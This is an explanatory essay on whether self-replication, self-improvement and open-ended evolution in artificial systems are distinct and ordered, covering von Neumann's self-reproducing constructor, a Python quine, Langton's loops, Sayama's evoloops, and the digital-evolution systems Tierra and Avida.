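# Self-replication, self-improvement and open-ended evolution in artificial systems: are they separate achievements, and does one lead to the next?

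## What the three terms mean and how to test whether one leads to another

Since the 1940s, researchers have tried to give machines and computer programs three abilities: self-replication, self-improvement and open-ended evolution. Much of this work belongs to artificial life, a field that studies living systems by building artificial ones that behave like them. Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin, whose history of the subject begins with the chapter *Self-Reproducing Machines*, trace the idea of a machine that copies itself back to the late 1600s. They also found that, within ten years of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859), several writers were discussing machines that reproduce and evolve.

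The three abilities can be thought of as stages of a single process, in which a machine copies itself, its descendants improve, and the population goes on producing new kinds of machine without end. If so, anyone who sees a system copy itself should expect the other two abilities to follow. Testing this requires definitions strict enough to show when a system has one ability and lacks another.

### The three terms

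A system replicates itself when its own activity produces a working copy of the system. A computer worm, for example, is a program that sends copies of itself from one computer to the next. If an engineer installs the same chatbot on a thousand servers, the chatbot has not replicated itself, because the engineer made the copies.

A worm needs computers and a network that it did not make, but if that ruled out self-replication, nothing would qualify. Taylor and Dorin hold that no system is truly self-reproducing, since copying always results from a structure and a suitable environment acting together. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, makes the same point with viruses, which use a host cell's machinery, and with people, who need a mate and essential amino acids from their food. Systems differ in how much the environment contributes. A machine that relies mostly on the laws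 of its environment to copy it can be very simple, as Taylor and Dorin explain in their closing chapter, *The Next Evolution*. A machine that controls more of the process must be more complex but can reproduce in a wider range of places.

Self-improvement means that a system changes its own code, tools or weights (the numbers a neural network learns in training) so that it does its tasks better. A simple example is a spam filter that adjusts itself whenever its user marks a message as junk. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) contrasts AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself inside a fixed framework that people had designed, with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that repeatedly modifies its own software and tests the changes on programming problems. Some of those changes can also make the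 agent better at modifying itself. Self-improvement is recursive when the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. The spam filter's self-improvement is not recursive, because catching more junk does not make it better at learning.

Open-ended evolution is evolution that keeps producing fundamentally new kinds of organism, a term that here includes programs and machines. No everyday program does this on its own. The nearest familiar example is open-source software as a whole. Programmers copy and alter one another's code, they copy the useful versions more often, and new kinds of program keep appearing.

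Researchers disagree about what has to continue for evolution to count as open-ended. In *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty*, Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues (2016) sorted the definitions in the literature into four groups: perpetual novelty, evolution without an upper bound, continual growth in complexity, and open-endedness as the essence of life. They object that "novelty", "complexity" and "life" are themselves hard to define. They also cite Taylor's earlier warning that open-ended evolution need not involve progress. A population could keep producing new forms forever without any being better than the last, which is one reason to distinguish novelty from improvement. Banzhaf and colleagues add that open-endedness, the general capacity to keep producing novelty, also appears outside biology, in languages, legal systems and mathematics.

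### What Darwinian evolution requires

Ordinary Darwinian evolution asks for less. Turney (2018), in *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution*, starts from a standard list of three conditions, which he takes from Robert Brandon:

- variation: the members of a population differ from one another;
- heredity: offspring resemble their parents in some of those differences;
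- differential fitness: different variants leave different numbers of offspring.

Suppose a computer worm occasionally makes an error when it copies itself, and one error gets a copy past a common mail filter. The altered worm passes the error on, its descendants reach more computers, and after a while most worms carry it. Only viable offspring, meaning those that can reproduce, count towards this spread. A worm can't pass on an error that stops it from copying itself.

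Evolution stops if any of its conditions is removed. Hintze gives the example of a language model that copies the file holding its own weights. Because the copies are exact, there is no variation, and the lineage will not evolve however long it runs.

Meeting all three conditions still guarantees only a limited kind of evolution. Turney gives the example of a molecule that speeds up the reaction that produces it. A slight change might make the reaction more efficient, and the improved version would then spread. But almost every other change would end the reaction, so there are very few variants to inherit and evolution soon stops. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) similarly suggests that without open-endedness, evolution on Earth might have produced well-adapted communities of microbes and then reached a limit of complexity. Researchers disagree about what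 removes that limit.

Evolution also differs from self-improvement in that it changes a lineage rather than an individual. In the story of the worm, no individual worm got better at anything, but the lineage improved because undirected errors arose and some worms left more descendants than others. A self-improving system changes itself during its own existence to score better on some task, and it needs no offspring or rivals to do so.

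Self-improvement is harder to distinguish from evolution when a machine designs an improved successor, which then designs the next one. Taylor and Dorin call this "a kind of supercharged evolutionary process". The comparison fits inheritance, since each version builds on the one before. It fits variation less well because a designer, unlike a mutating worm, chooses its changes.

### Who does the copying

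Engineers often use evolution as a tool, and Hintze's example is the bus timetable. A program called a genetic algorithm holds a set of candidate timetables and scores each one, say by how long passengers wait. It discards the poor ones, copies the good ones with small random changes, and repeats. The process has variation, heredity and differential fitness, and the timetables improve, but they cannot copy themselves. An outer loop, which is a program written by people that works on the candidates from outside, copies, tests and selects them.

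Evolution therefore needs replicators but not self-replicators. A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose structure affects how often it gets copied. A timetable is a replicator in this sense, although it doesn't copy itself.

What counts as success depends on who controls the loop. In the timetable program, the engineer defines success by writing the scoring rule. Where organisms copy themselves, success means leaving descendants, and any trait that helps them do so will spread, whether or not it is useful to people. In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) draws this contrast between an imposed fitness function and natural selection, and asks how to introduce an imposed function without losing the drive for continued evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply a similar distinction to AI in *Evolvable AI*. In their "breeder"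 scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, so they can stop the process by ceasing to breed. In their "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from the surroundings.

Klainerman sets a related requirement for self-improvement. He argues that improving particular components under human direction is radically different from a process that sustains itself with only computing resources, power and data.

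Some systems are borderline cases. In Hintze's own experiments, a program he calls the box runs each small language model's code, samples the model's output and keeps the population at a fixed size by drawing the next generation at random from the offspring. But the box never inspects a genome or determines what an offspring will be. The parent's code and weights do the constructing and copying. By the definition above, this is self-replication in an environment that provides a lot of help, though a stricter reader could draw the boundary elsewhere.

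### Distinct, and in order?

Self-replication, self-improvement and open-ended evolution are distinct achievements if each can occur without the others. Whether they come in an order is a separate question. "Order" can mean that one achievement logically requires another or that one tends to bring another about, and these two claims need different evidence.

A single clear case can refute either claim in its strict form. If A occurs and B does not follow, A is not enough to bring about B, and if B occurs without A, B does not need A. For example, a worm that makes only exact copies shows that self-replication does not by itself bring improvement. The spam filter shows that self-improvement does not need self-replication, and the timetables show that evolution by selection does not need it either.

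These counterexamples are easy to find, and someone who thinks that one achievement, A, leads to another, B, can reply in three ways. The first is to narrow the claim, for example by saying that replication *with heritable errors and competition* leads to improvement. This is a better claim, and refuting it requires a different counterexample. The second is to say that B may take longer, since a system that has produced nothing new in a week might do so in a year. The strongest counterexamples to this reply include a reason why B cannot follow, such as the lack of variation in exact copying. A population that merely stopped producing novelty while someone watched is weaker evidence. The third is to claim only that A tends to lead to B. A single counterexample settles little here, just as one rainy day without a flood doesn't show that rain can't cause floods.

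Definitions can also settle a question without evidence. Open-ended evolution needs heredity because all evolution does by definition, so no experiment could show otherwise. Whether it needs organisms that copy *themselves* is still an open question.

The strict test does not cover a looser relation, in which one development is a stepping stone to another. A stepping stone is an intermediate form that makes a later, harder one reachable, whether or not it looked useful at the time. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) uses the term for intermediate developments through which open-ended evolution could itself evolve. Taylor and Dorin describe a possible example in engineering. Instead of designing a complicated self-reproducing machine from first principles, engineers could release a much simpler replicator and let it evolve towards the complicated design. Finding another way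 to that design would show that the simple replicator was not necessary, but it could still have been useful.

### Reasons for expecting one order or another

The case for putting replication first is Darwin's argument applied to machines. Copies differ, some leave more copies than others, and the population gets better at whatever helps it to reproduce. The living world shows what this process can produce given enough time. Taylor and Dorin recount in *From Idea to Reality* that von Neumann, who worked out the first theory of self-reproducing machines, treated self-reproduction and evolution as means to more complex machines. *Closing the Loop* (2024) places the onset of open-ended evolution at self-replication. Taylor's first requirement for open-ended evolution is individuals that reproduce robustly, meaning that the process cannot keep going without them.

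*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) presents replication combined with evolution as a powerful route to both intelligence and life. But it treats replication as an abstract, probabilistic process and focuses on survival in complex environments. It therefore supports the step from evolution to intelligence better than the step from self-replication to evolution.

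The three-stage sequence is best read as a combination of such claims about pairs. The three steps in Taylor and Dorin's history are steps in human thinking. People first saw animals as machines, then supposed that machines might evolve, and then studied how to build them. Historical order can mislead about whether one stage leads to the next. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024) reviews the work that followed evoloops, an evolving variant of Christopher Langton's earlier self-copying patterns. Copying came first in that case, but Langton's patterns did not turn into evoloops on their own, and a researcher had to design the variant.

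Digital copying also gives a reason to expect replication to end evolution. Most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so selection favours accurate copying. In organisms, Hintze notes, chance and the resources that accurate copying requires keep errors from vanishing. A program's error rate can fall to zero, which leaves no new variation for selection to act on. Many engineers who work on self-copying factories try to prevent evolution because they fear behaviour they did not plan.

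Other work orders the steps differently. Hintze asked various language models to write a self-replicating program, and only some of the large, capable ones managed it, which suggests that ability comes before replication. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network, similarly presents *Evolvable AI* as a warning that further development of AI agents may soon produce systems that meet all the criteria for Darwinian evolution. In both cases, the ability need not come from self-improvement, since people can train a capable model. *Hyperagents* (2026) reverses the last two steps, treating open-ended AI systems as already possible and compounding improvement as what comes next.

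### Four questions for any case

Four questions are enough to separate the achievements in a given system. Does the system copy itself, does an outer loop copy it, or does nothing copy it? What do the copies inherit, and are changes inherited too? Does anything improve, and if so, is it one system, a lineage, or the ability to improve? Does the system keep producing novelty, or does it eventually stop? The answer to the last question depends partly on how long the observer watched and what they count as new. The answers for some everyday examples are below.

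| Example | What copies it? | What do copies inherit? | What improves? | Does novelty continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm that copies itself exactly | The worm, on computers it did not make | The whole program, unchanged | Nothing | No |
| Spam filter that learns from its user | Nothing | There are no copies | The filter's sorting of mail | No |
| Bus timetables in a genetic algorithm | An outer loop | The timetable, with random changes | The timetables' scores, over generations | No; the search settles on good timetables |
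| Open-source software as a whole | Programmers | Source code, with deliberate changes | Whatever programmers and users value | Yes, so far |

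## Von Neumann's constructor and the self-copying loops

John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another at least as complicated as itself in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture of September 1948, and again in a series of lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

Organisms produce others like themselves, and very simple organisms have had much more elaborate descendants. Machines, however, seem bound to make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another one seems to need a full description of its product as well as rules for assembling it. Von Neumann concluded that there must be a minimum number of parts a machine needs to make others as complicated as itself or more so, and that machines with fewer parts can only make simpler ones. He guessed that this minimum would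 run into the millions if the parts came in one or two dozen simple kinds. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for this threshold rather than for self-copying as such.

### Constructor, copier and controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts, including girders, muscles, logic switches, and tools for welding and cutting. He left fuel and energy out of the problem. The machine could in principle copy itself by inspecting its own body, but its parts connect in all directions, so it would be hard to keep track of which ones it had already listed. He therefore gave the machine a description to work from, written as a long chain of parts, like a punched tape. A chain is easy to copy because there is only one path along it.

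Write φ(X) for the description of a machine X. The design has three parts:

- The constructor A reads φ(X) and builds X from loose parts, using up the description as it goes.
- The copier B turns one description into two, without carrying out any of the instructions in it.
- The controller C switches A and B on in the right order, joins their products and cuts them loose.

Suppose the machine A + B + C holds the description of some machine X. C first makes B turn φ(X) into two copies. It then makes A build X, which uses up one of them. Finally, C attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the pair:

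(A + B + C) + φ(X) produces X + φ(X)

X can be any machine, so it can be A + B + C:

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C) produces (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C)

The new machine has everything the old one started with, so it can repeat the process. The old machine can't, because its last description went to the new one. Arthur Burks, who edited the lectures after von Neumann's death, noted that B only has to make three copies instead of two to leave one for the old machine.

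Without the copier, the description would have to describe itself as well as the machine, so it would have to contain a second description, which would have to contain a third, and so on without end. Von Neumann's description covers only A, B and C, and B copies it for the new machine. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as an object to copy. Cells do the same with DNA, translating it into proteins and copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann described this arrangement several years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953.

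### The passenger D

Von Neumann then added a part D, which can be any machine and has no role in copying. *From Idea to Reality* traces this generality to Turing's idea of a universal computer and to von Neumann's wish for machines that do useful work besides reproducing.

(A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C + D) produces (A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D)

Now suppose that one element somewhere changes at random. If the change falls in A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to copy itself. If it falls in the part of the description that covers A, B or C, the machine builds an offspring with faulty copying machinery, and that offspring is sterile. But if it falls in the part that covers D, the description now specifies a different passenger, D′. A builds D′ as readily as it would have built D, and B copies the altered description without regard to its content:

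(A + B + C + D) + φ(A + B + C + D′) produces (A + B + C + D′) + φ(A + B + C + D′)

Every later generation has D′. Reproduction carries on as before, because nothing in A, B or C depends on what the passenger is.

### A program that prints itself

A program that prints its own text, which programmers call a quine, uses the same trick. This one is in the programming language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s) # hello'
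print(s % s) # hello
```

Python ignores everything after the `#` on the second line, so the word "hello" is a passenger.

The first line stores the text between the outer quotation marks under the name `s`. In that text, `\n` stands for a line break and `%r` for a gap. On the second line, `s % s` fills the gap with a quoted copy of the whole text, and `print` outputs the result. The output begins with `s = `, followed by the quoted copy, in which Python writes the line break as `\n` again. This completes the first line. Python then prints the line break and the rest of the stored text, `print(s %% s) # hello`, with `%%` reduced to `%`. The two printed lines match the program exactly.

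Small changes to the program have the effects that von Neumann predicted for his machine:

- Change "hello" to "hullo" in the stored text only. The program prints "hullo" on both lines, and so do all its descendants.
- Change "hello" to "hullo" on the second line only. The program prints "hello" on both lines, and the change disappears after one generation.
- Change `print` to `prunt` in the stored text. The program still prints an offspring, but the offspring contains an instruction that Python does not recognise, and it prints nothing.

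A quine depends heavily on its environment. Python performs most of a constructor's functions, and someone has to run each printed copy.

### Trivial and non-trivial replication

Von Neumann's model of floating machine parts was hard to treat mathematically, so at the suggestion of the mathematician Stanisław Ulam he moved the theory to a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each take one of a fixed number of states. Every cell follows the same rule, which updates its state according to the states of its neighbours. A "machine" is then a pattern of states. Von Neumann's rule used 29 states. In the manuscript, which he left unfinished, he posed self-reproduction and evolution as separate questions. He expected to answer yes to the first, but thought that nobody could answer the second until "efficiency" had a clearer meaning.

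In a cellular automaton, copying can be very easy. In 1962 Edward Moore proposed that a pattern replicates itself if, for any number you name, there comes a time when the grid contains at least that many copies. Some patterns pass this test without doing anything one would want to call reproduction. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata*, the review that Hiroki Sayama and Chrystopher Nehaniv wrote in 2024, describes a family of rules that copy any starting pattern. The simplest one works on a single row, where a cell is on at the next step if exactly one of its two neighbours is on now. Starting from two neighbouring cells that are on, the row goes through these steps:

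```
0 0 1 1 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 0
1 1 0 0 1 1
```

There are now two copies of the original pair. The grid's rule did all the copying, and the pattern contributed only its shape. This is trivial replication. In non-trivial replication, the copying depends on the structure and activity of what is copied.

Several people have tried to make that boundary exact. McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, follows three attempts:

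- Burks required the replicator to be a general-purpose computer as well. In 1973 Gabor Herman defeated this by designing cells that spread like a crystal and also contain the working head of such a computer. His cells were simpler than von Neumann's.
- Christopher Langton required the replicator to use its description in von Neumann's two ways, by carrying it out and by copying it.
- Von Neumann himself had noted that growing crystals make copies, though nobody wants to credit them with reproduction. He suggested that self-reproduction should include the ability to pass on mutations.

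The 2024 review adopts von Neumann's criterion and reserves the word "self-reproduction" for copying that can pass on changes. This is sensible for studying evolution, but it does not exclude every trivial case. The rule for the single row would copy an altered pattern just as well as the original, so in a sense it passes on changes. All patterns multiply at the same rate, though, so selection cannot act on them.

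### Langton's loop copies itself and does not evolve

Von Neumann's pattern was too large to run on the computers of his time. In 1995 Umberto Pesavento and Renato Nobili published the first full implementation of a self-copying machine of his type, using a slightly extended version of his rule with 32 states. The machine's body has 6,329 cells, its tape has 145,315, and it needs about 63 billion steps to make one copy.

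Langton dropped the requirement that the machine be able to build arbitrary patterns, and in 1984 he presented a pattern that could build only itself. Nehaniv (2005) reports in *Self-Replication, Evolvability and Asynchronicity in Stochastic Worlds* that it has 86 cells, each with 8 possible states, and produces its first copy after 151 steps.

Langton's loop is a square ring with an arm sticking out of one corner. A sequence of signals circulates inside the ring and acts as its description. At the corner where the arm begins, each signal splits in two. One copy continues round the ring, and the other travels to the tip of the arm, where it makes the arm grow or turn left. After the sequence has gone round four times, the arm has closed into a second ring, which already contains its own circulating signals. The connection then breaks and both rings start again. The loop meets Langton's criterion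 because it uses its signals in von Neumann's two ways, as instructions to follow and as data to copy.

The loops fill the available space with copies, but they do not evolve. The rule is deterministic and the copies are exact, so there is no variation. Langton thought this was all that was missing, and wrote in 1986 that introducing variation into a colony of such loops would give "a sufficient basis for the process of evolution". But the loops have two other problems. Old loops stay where they are and clog the grid, so there is no turnover of generations. The rule also works only for intact loops, so a damaged one is likely to stop working rather than become a new variety.

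Researchers who followed Langton mostly worked on other aspects of the loop. Some made it smaller by removing first one side of the sheath around the signals and then the other. Others gave it extra computing power that it did not need for copying, and this did not lead to evolution either. The 2024 review casts doubt on whether the smallest loops are non-trivial, and McMullin calls even Langton's original loop "clearly (?) trivial" (the question mark is his).

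Evolution can also produce loops of this general kind. In 1997 Jason Lohn and James Reggia used an evolutionary algorithm to search for rules and patterns that replicate. It found some, and they unexpectedly moved around while copying themselves. The algorithm did the selecting from outside, so selection came before self-replication and produced it.

### Evoloops evolve towards smaller loops

Sayama solved the two remaining problems. He first made a version of Langton's loop that could die. When its cells meet a situation that the rule does not otherwise cover, they enter a dissolving state, which spreads through the connected cells and erases them, freeing the space for other loops. He then rewrote the rule so that loops could survive many kinds of collision, and published the result, the evoloop, in 1999. It uses 9 states, one more than Langton's loop.

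Variation in Sayama's evoloop comes from collisions between loops, not from an added source of random mutation. When a growing arm runs into another loop, the collision disturbs the signals travelling along them, and sometimes a loop emerges with an altered sequence. If it can still copy itself, its offspring inherit the alteration. The rule contains no measure of fitness and no representation of individuals, since each cell responds only to its own state and those of its four nearest neighbours. The system is deterministic, so the same starting pattern always leads to the same evolutionary history. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* calls the evoloop the first case of self-reproducers in von Neumann's sense evolving by natural selection. Sayama co-wrote that review, but Nehaniv had already reached a similar judgement in 2005, when he called the evoloop apparently the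 first convincing evolutionary process in a cellular automaton.

Selection favoured the evoloops that copied themselves fastest and survived collisions best. Small loops have less to build, so they took over, and loop size fell to the minimum the rule allows. The loops improved only in the sense that they left more descendants. Von Neumann had hoped that evolution would lead to more complicated machines, but the evoloops became simpler.

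Von Neumann's passenger D would probably face the same pressure. A D that does nothing for reproduction still takes time and parts to build, so a machine whose description has lost it will finish its copies sooner. His scheme allows D to become more complicated, but selection will favour that only if machines with a more complicated D leave more offspring in their environment.

Chris Salzberg and Sayama later recorded the genetic sequence of every loop that appeared in their simulations. They found far more diversity than anyone had noticed, and the sequences kept changing long after the loops had stopped shrinking. An observer who measured only size would have concluded too early that evolution had stopped. But these changes among loops of minimum size fell far short of producing new kinds of organism.

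### Later attempts to keep evolution going

Much of the later work described in the 2024 review tests whether adding another feature of living things keeps the loops diverse. Sayama gave the loops ways to protect themselves from attack, which helped maintain a variety of species. Nicolas Oros and Nehaniv made loops that have a form of sex, exchanging genetic material when they collide. They then made this ability heritable, so that a lineage could lose it, and found that sex could persist and that it affected the number of species. Nehaniv also showed that loops can evolve when the cells update at different times, which matters because nature has no central clock.

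After about ten years of little activity, researchers turned to grids in which states vary continuously. The best-known is Bert Chan's Lenia, in which smooth, lifelike patterns move, interact and sometimes copy themselves. Patterns in the early versions replicated but did not evolve by natural selection. In newer versions, including systems by Chan and by Erwan Plantec and colleagues, each region of the grid has its own rule parameters. These parameters spread with the patterns and mutate as they spread, so different species can share one grid.

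In 2017, Alyssa Adams and colleagues let the rule of a one-dimensional cellular automaton change over time. They found that this could produce unbounded innovation, most effectively when the changes depended on the state of the system. The process involved no self-copying patterns, which suggests that open-ended novelty is possible without replicators.

None of this work has produced a population of self-copying patterns that evolves without limit. According to the review, one or a few successful species ended up dominating nearly all of these systems. Changing environments help, but may not do so indefinitely.

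### Does open-ended evolution need a separate description?

The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee made a well-known argument that it does, based on what he called semantic closure. A string of symbols does nothing by itself, and it describes a machine only because other machinery reads it in a particular way. In a cell, the molecules that read the genes are themselves made from instructions in the genes. "Closure" refers to the fact that the description specifies its own reader.

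On this argument, evolution would need such an arrangement for two reasons. First, copying a description is equally simple whatever it describes, so an organism can become much more complicated without needing a new method of inheritance. Second, offspring inherit the reader as well as the description, so evolution can change what the symbols mean and therefore what they can describe. If the reader is a fixed part of the environment, its designer has set the limits in advance. Taylor worries about this in digital organisms whose instruction set is built into a simulated processor.

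*The Origin and Evolution of Information Handling* (López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson, 2024) uses a mathematical model of living organisation that can represent both von Neumann's constructor and Pattee's distinction between symbol and function. The model's instructions are separate from the machinery they guide, which allows heritable variation while the system continues to produce its own machinery. This is evidence that the arrangement works in principle, though other arrangements may also work.

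The second reason, about changing the reader, looks weaker than the first. The description in von Neumann's constructor includes the reader, but changes to that part make the offspring sterile. The genetic code has barely changed for most of life's history, yet organisms have become far more complex. An evolving reader may be useful, but it is hard to argue from these cases that evolution depends on it.

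The first reason holds up better, but it does not require separate machinery. An RNA strand that serves as a template for its own copying is equally easy to copy whatever its sequence, and it can also act as a catalyst. The 2024 review suggests that life may have begun with replicators of this kind, which copy their whole selves and have no separate description. Nobody knows how far they could have evolved. Life later divided the two roles between DNA and proteins, which is equally consistent with the separation being necessary for further evolution and with it being only a great advantage.

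Taylor points to another route to complexity, in which two organisms together produce something more complicated than either, for example by exchanging genes or merging. But all the organisms known to have done this have DNA, so they are not evidence that evolution could work without descriptions.

A separate description is not *sufficient* for complexity to grow. Langton's loop and the evoloop both have one, but Langton's loop does not evolve at all, and the evoloop evolves mainly towards smaller loops. The review calls Langton's criterion "neither necessary nor sufficient" for the growth of complexity. The double use of the description meets only one of Taylor's five requirements for open-ended evolution, the ability to produce more complex offspring.

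A defender can reply that the loops are a poor test, because their descriptions can specify only other loops. McMullin argues that von Neumann's real problem concerned a large class of machines, from simple to very complex, in which mutations can lead from any one to the others. On this view, we shouldn't expect much from descriptions unless they can specify all the machines in such a class. Von Neumann's constructor meets this condition. In 2011 Yinusa and Nehaniv altered its tape and obtained all the outcomes he had predicted, including a lineage that became more complex. But they chose the mutations themselves, and the automaton has no source of variation of its own.

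Even with such a source, it would probably not evolve far. Taylor calls von Neumann's automaton and its relatives "evolutionary non-starters" in practice, because they cannot maintain or repair themselves and a disturbance from a neighbour can destroy them. Von Neumann recognised the general problem in his Illinois lectures, where he observed that engineers design computers to stop at the first error, whereas organisms work around errors. He said that an organism built on the engineers' principle would not run for a millisecond.

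This objection applies to von Neumann's 29-state automaton more than to the logic of A, B, C and D. Sayama rewrote the rule of a grid to make a self-copying loop, the evoloop, robust enough to evolve, and Hintze has since reused von Neumann's scheme with language models. But nobody has combined the robustness of the evoloop with the range of the universal constructor. The 2024 review lists Darwinian evolution in a population of von Neumann's constructors as an open problem, along with the protection against collisions that it would require. Thomas Ray's Tierra, a world of self-copying computer programs, avoided this fragility by preventing programs from overwriting one another.

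## Tierra and Avida

Thomas Ray, an ecologist at the University of Delaware, built Tierra around 1990 to start an evolutionary process inside a computer and see what evolved. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) argued that the organisms had to copy themselves, because a simulator that copied them would impose its author's standard of success and rule out ways of succeeding that nobody had thought of. He described his first results as open-ended evolution.

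Few researchers now accept that description, although Tierra's programs did evolve in ways that surprised their author. Avida, which Christoph Adami's group modelled on Tierra, added rewards for programs that did calculations. The two systems are the best-studied test of whether self-replication with variation leads to improvement and to endless novelty.

### How Tierra works

Tierra is a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions, which Ray called the soup. Each program in the soup occupies its own block of memory and has its own simulated processor. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It is 80 instructions long and can only copy itself:

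1. It searches for the patterns that mark its beginning and end, and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It reserves an empty block of memory of that length.
3. It runs its copying routine, which copies the program into the block one instruction at a time.
4. It executes a "divide" instruction. The block becomes a separate program with its own processor, and the parent starts on its next copy.

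The first copy takes 839 steps of processor time, and each later one takes 813. In Tierra, processor time corresponds to energy and memory to living space. The simulator gives each program a short turn on the processor. When the soup is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the front of a queue. New programs join at the back, so the oldest usually go first, but a program that keeps causing errors moves forward and is removed sooner.

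Variation comes from faults that Ray built in. The simulator flips a random bit about once for every 10,000 instructions it executes and about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. It also executes some instructions slightly incorrectly, for example by adding two instead of one.

In an ordinary machine language, almost any random change breaks a program. Ray made his language less brittle by borrowing two features from molecular biology. First, it has only 32 instructions, comparable to the 20 amino acids in proteins. Second, its jumps from one part of a program to another use short patterns of zeros and ones instead of numerical addresses. The pattern follows the jump instruction, and the processor continues from the nearest place that has the opposite pattern, so a jump followed by 0001 leads to 1110. Such a jump still works when the code around it moves.

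A program can write only to its own block and the block it has reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any code nearby, including other programs' code.

### Parasites, resistance and shorter programs

A single flipped bit can cause the ancestor to produce a parasite. The pattern 1100 marks the start of the ancestor's copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the whole program. If a mutation changes the first pattern into the second, the program stops searching for its end too early and measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80. The program then copies only its first 45 instructions, so its offspring has no copying routine.

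This offspring is a parasite. It can't reproduce alone in the soup, but when it calls for a copying routine, the search continues into neighbouring programs. If there is an intact routine within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions, the processor runs it and copies the parasite. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. They didn't harm their hosts directly, but competed with them for processor time and memory.

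Other programs then evolved that exploited or resisted the ones already there:

| Length in instructions | Type | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor | Copies itself |
| 45 | Parasite | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| 79 | Resistant host | Copies itself, and the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| 51 | New parasite | Gets round the resistance of a 79-instruction host |
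| 80 | Hyper-parasite | Copies itself and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| 61 | Social hyper-parasite | Copies itself only when it has similar neighbours |
| 27 | Cheater | Captures processors as they pass between social programs |

The hyper-parasite differs from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaces the parasite's record of its own position and length with those of the hyper-parasite. From then on, the parasite's processor makes hyper-parasites instead of returning to the parasite's code. This drove the parasites to extinction.

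No rule rewarded parasitism or resistance, so these results support Ray's argument about letting programs do their own copying. Parasites also helped maintain variety. Ray switched off mutation and put hosts of 20 lengths in one soup, and after 30 million instructions only 8 lengths remained. When he repeated the run with a parasite added, 16 lengths survived, including the parasite's.

The programs also became much faster at copying themselves. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes runs in which selection favoured short programs. The shortest that evolved had 22 instructions and could copy itself in 146 steps, 5.75 times faster than the ancestor. A run of 15 billion instructions produced a 36-instruction program that used a programming technique called loop unrolling. The ancestor copied one instruction, checked whether it had finished, and jumped back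 to copy the next. The evolved program copied three instructions between checks, which reduced the number of steps needed to copy each instruction from ten to six. Ray called its code "mixed up but functional".

As with the evoloop, the improvement was in the lineage's ability to leave descendants, and it eventually stopped. Each run reached a minimum program length that it could not get below, however long it continued. This minimum was 22 instructions in some runs and 27 or 30 in others. A run stuck at 30 had reached a program that no small change could improve, even though better programs existed.

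Ray also tried giving programs processor time in proportion to their length, so that short ones had no built-in advantage. Programs in these populations stayed about 80 instructions long while the system executed hundreds of millions of instructions or more, then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. Long periods of stability then alternated with bursts of change within that range, but no population moved far outside it. Two of the populations died out, probably because their longer programs picked up too many copying errors.

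### Avida rewards calculation

In Avida, programs live on a grid, one to a cell. An offspring takes its parent's cell or one of the eight around it, replacing any program already there. The programs copy themselves, as in Tierra, but they can also read in numbers, and they get extra processor time for outputting the correct answer to a logic problem. Avida therefore combines natural selection with a standard of success imposed by researchers, who choose which calculations to reward.

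In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how evolution produces something that needs many parts working together. They chose EQU ("equals"), a function that compares two strings of bits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree, so 0011 and 0101 give 1001. Avida's only logic instruction is `nand`, which outputs 0 if both inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five `nand` operations, plus other instructions to move the right numbers to the right places.

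The researchers rewarded programs for performing EQU and eight simpler functions. Performing a function that needs at least *n* `nand` operations multiplies a program's processor time by 2ⁿ, so the simplest functions double it and EQU multiplies it by 32. These rewards multiply together, so a program that performs all nine functions gets more than 33 million times as much processor time as one of the same length that performs none.

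Each population began as 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program that could copy itself but could not do any logic. It then evolved for a period equal to almost 16,000 generations of that ancestor. The results depended on which functions earned a reward:

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 |
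| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tried out more genotypes, about 21 million on average compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded. Their programs were shorter and reproduced faster. They failed because no simpler function was rewarded, so selection did not favor the intermediate steps toward EQU. No particular simpler function was essential, since EQU evolved in at least one population under each of the 36 reward schemes that left out one or two of them.

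Some of the mutations that led to EQU were harmful when they occurred. Lenski and colleagues traced one lineage mutation by mutation, and EQU appeared at step 111. The mutation at step 110 had destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. When they reversed that mutation in the first program to perform EQU, the program could no longer perform EQU. In 3 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the function depended on a harmful mutation that had occurred one step earlier.

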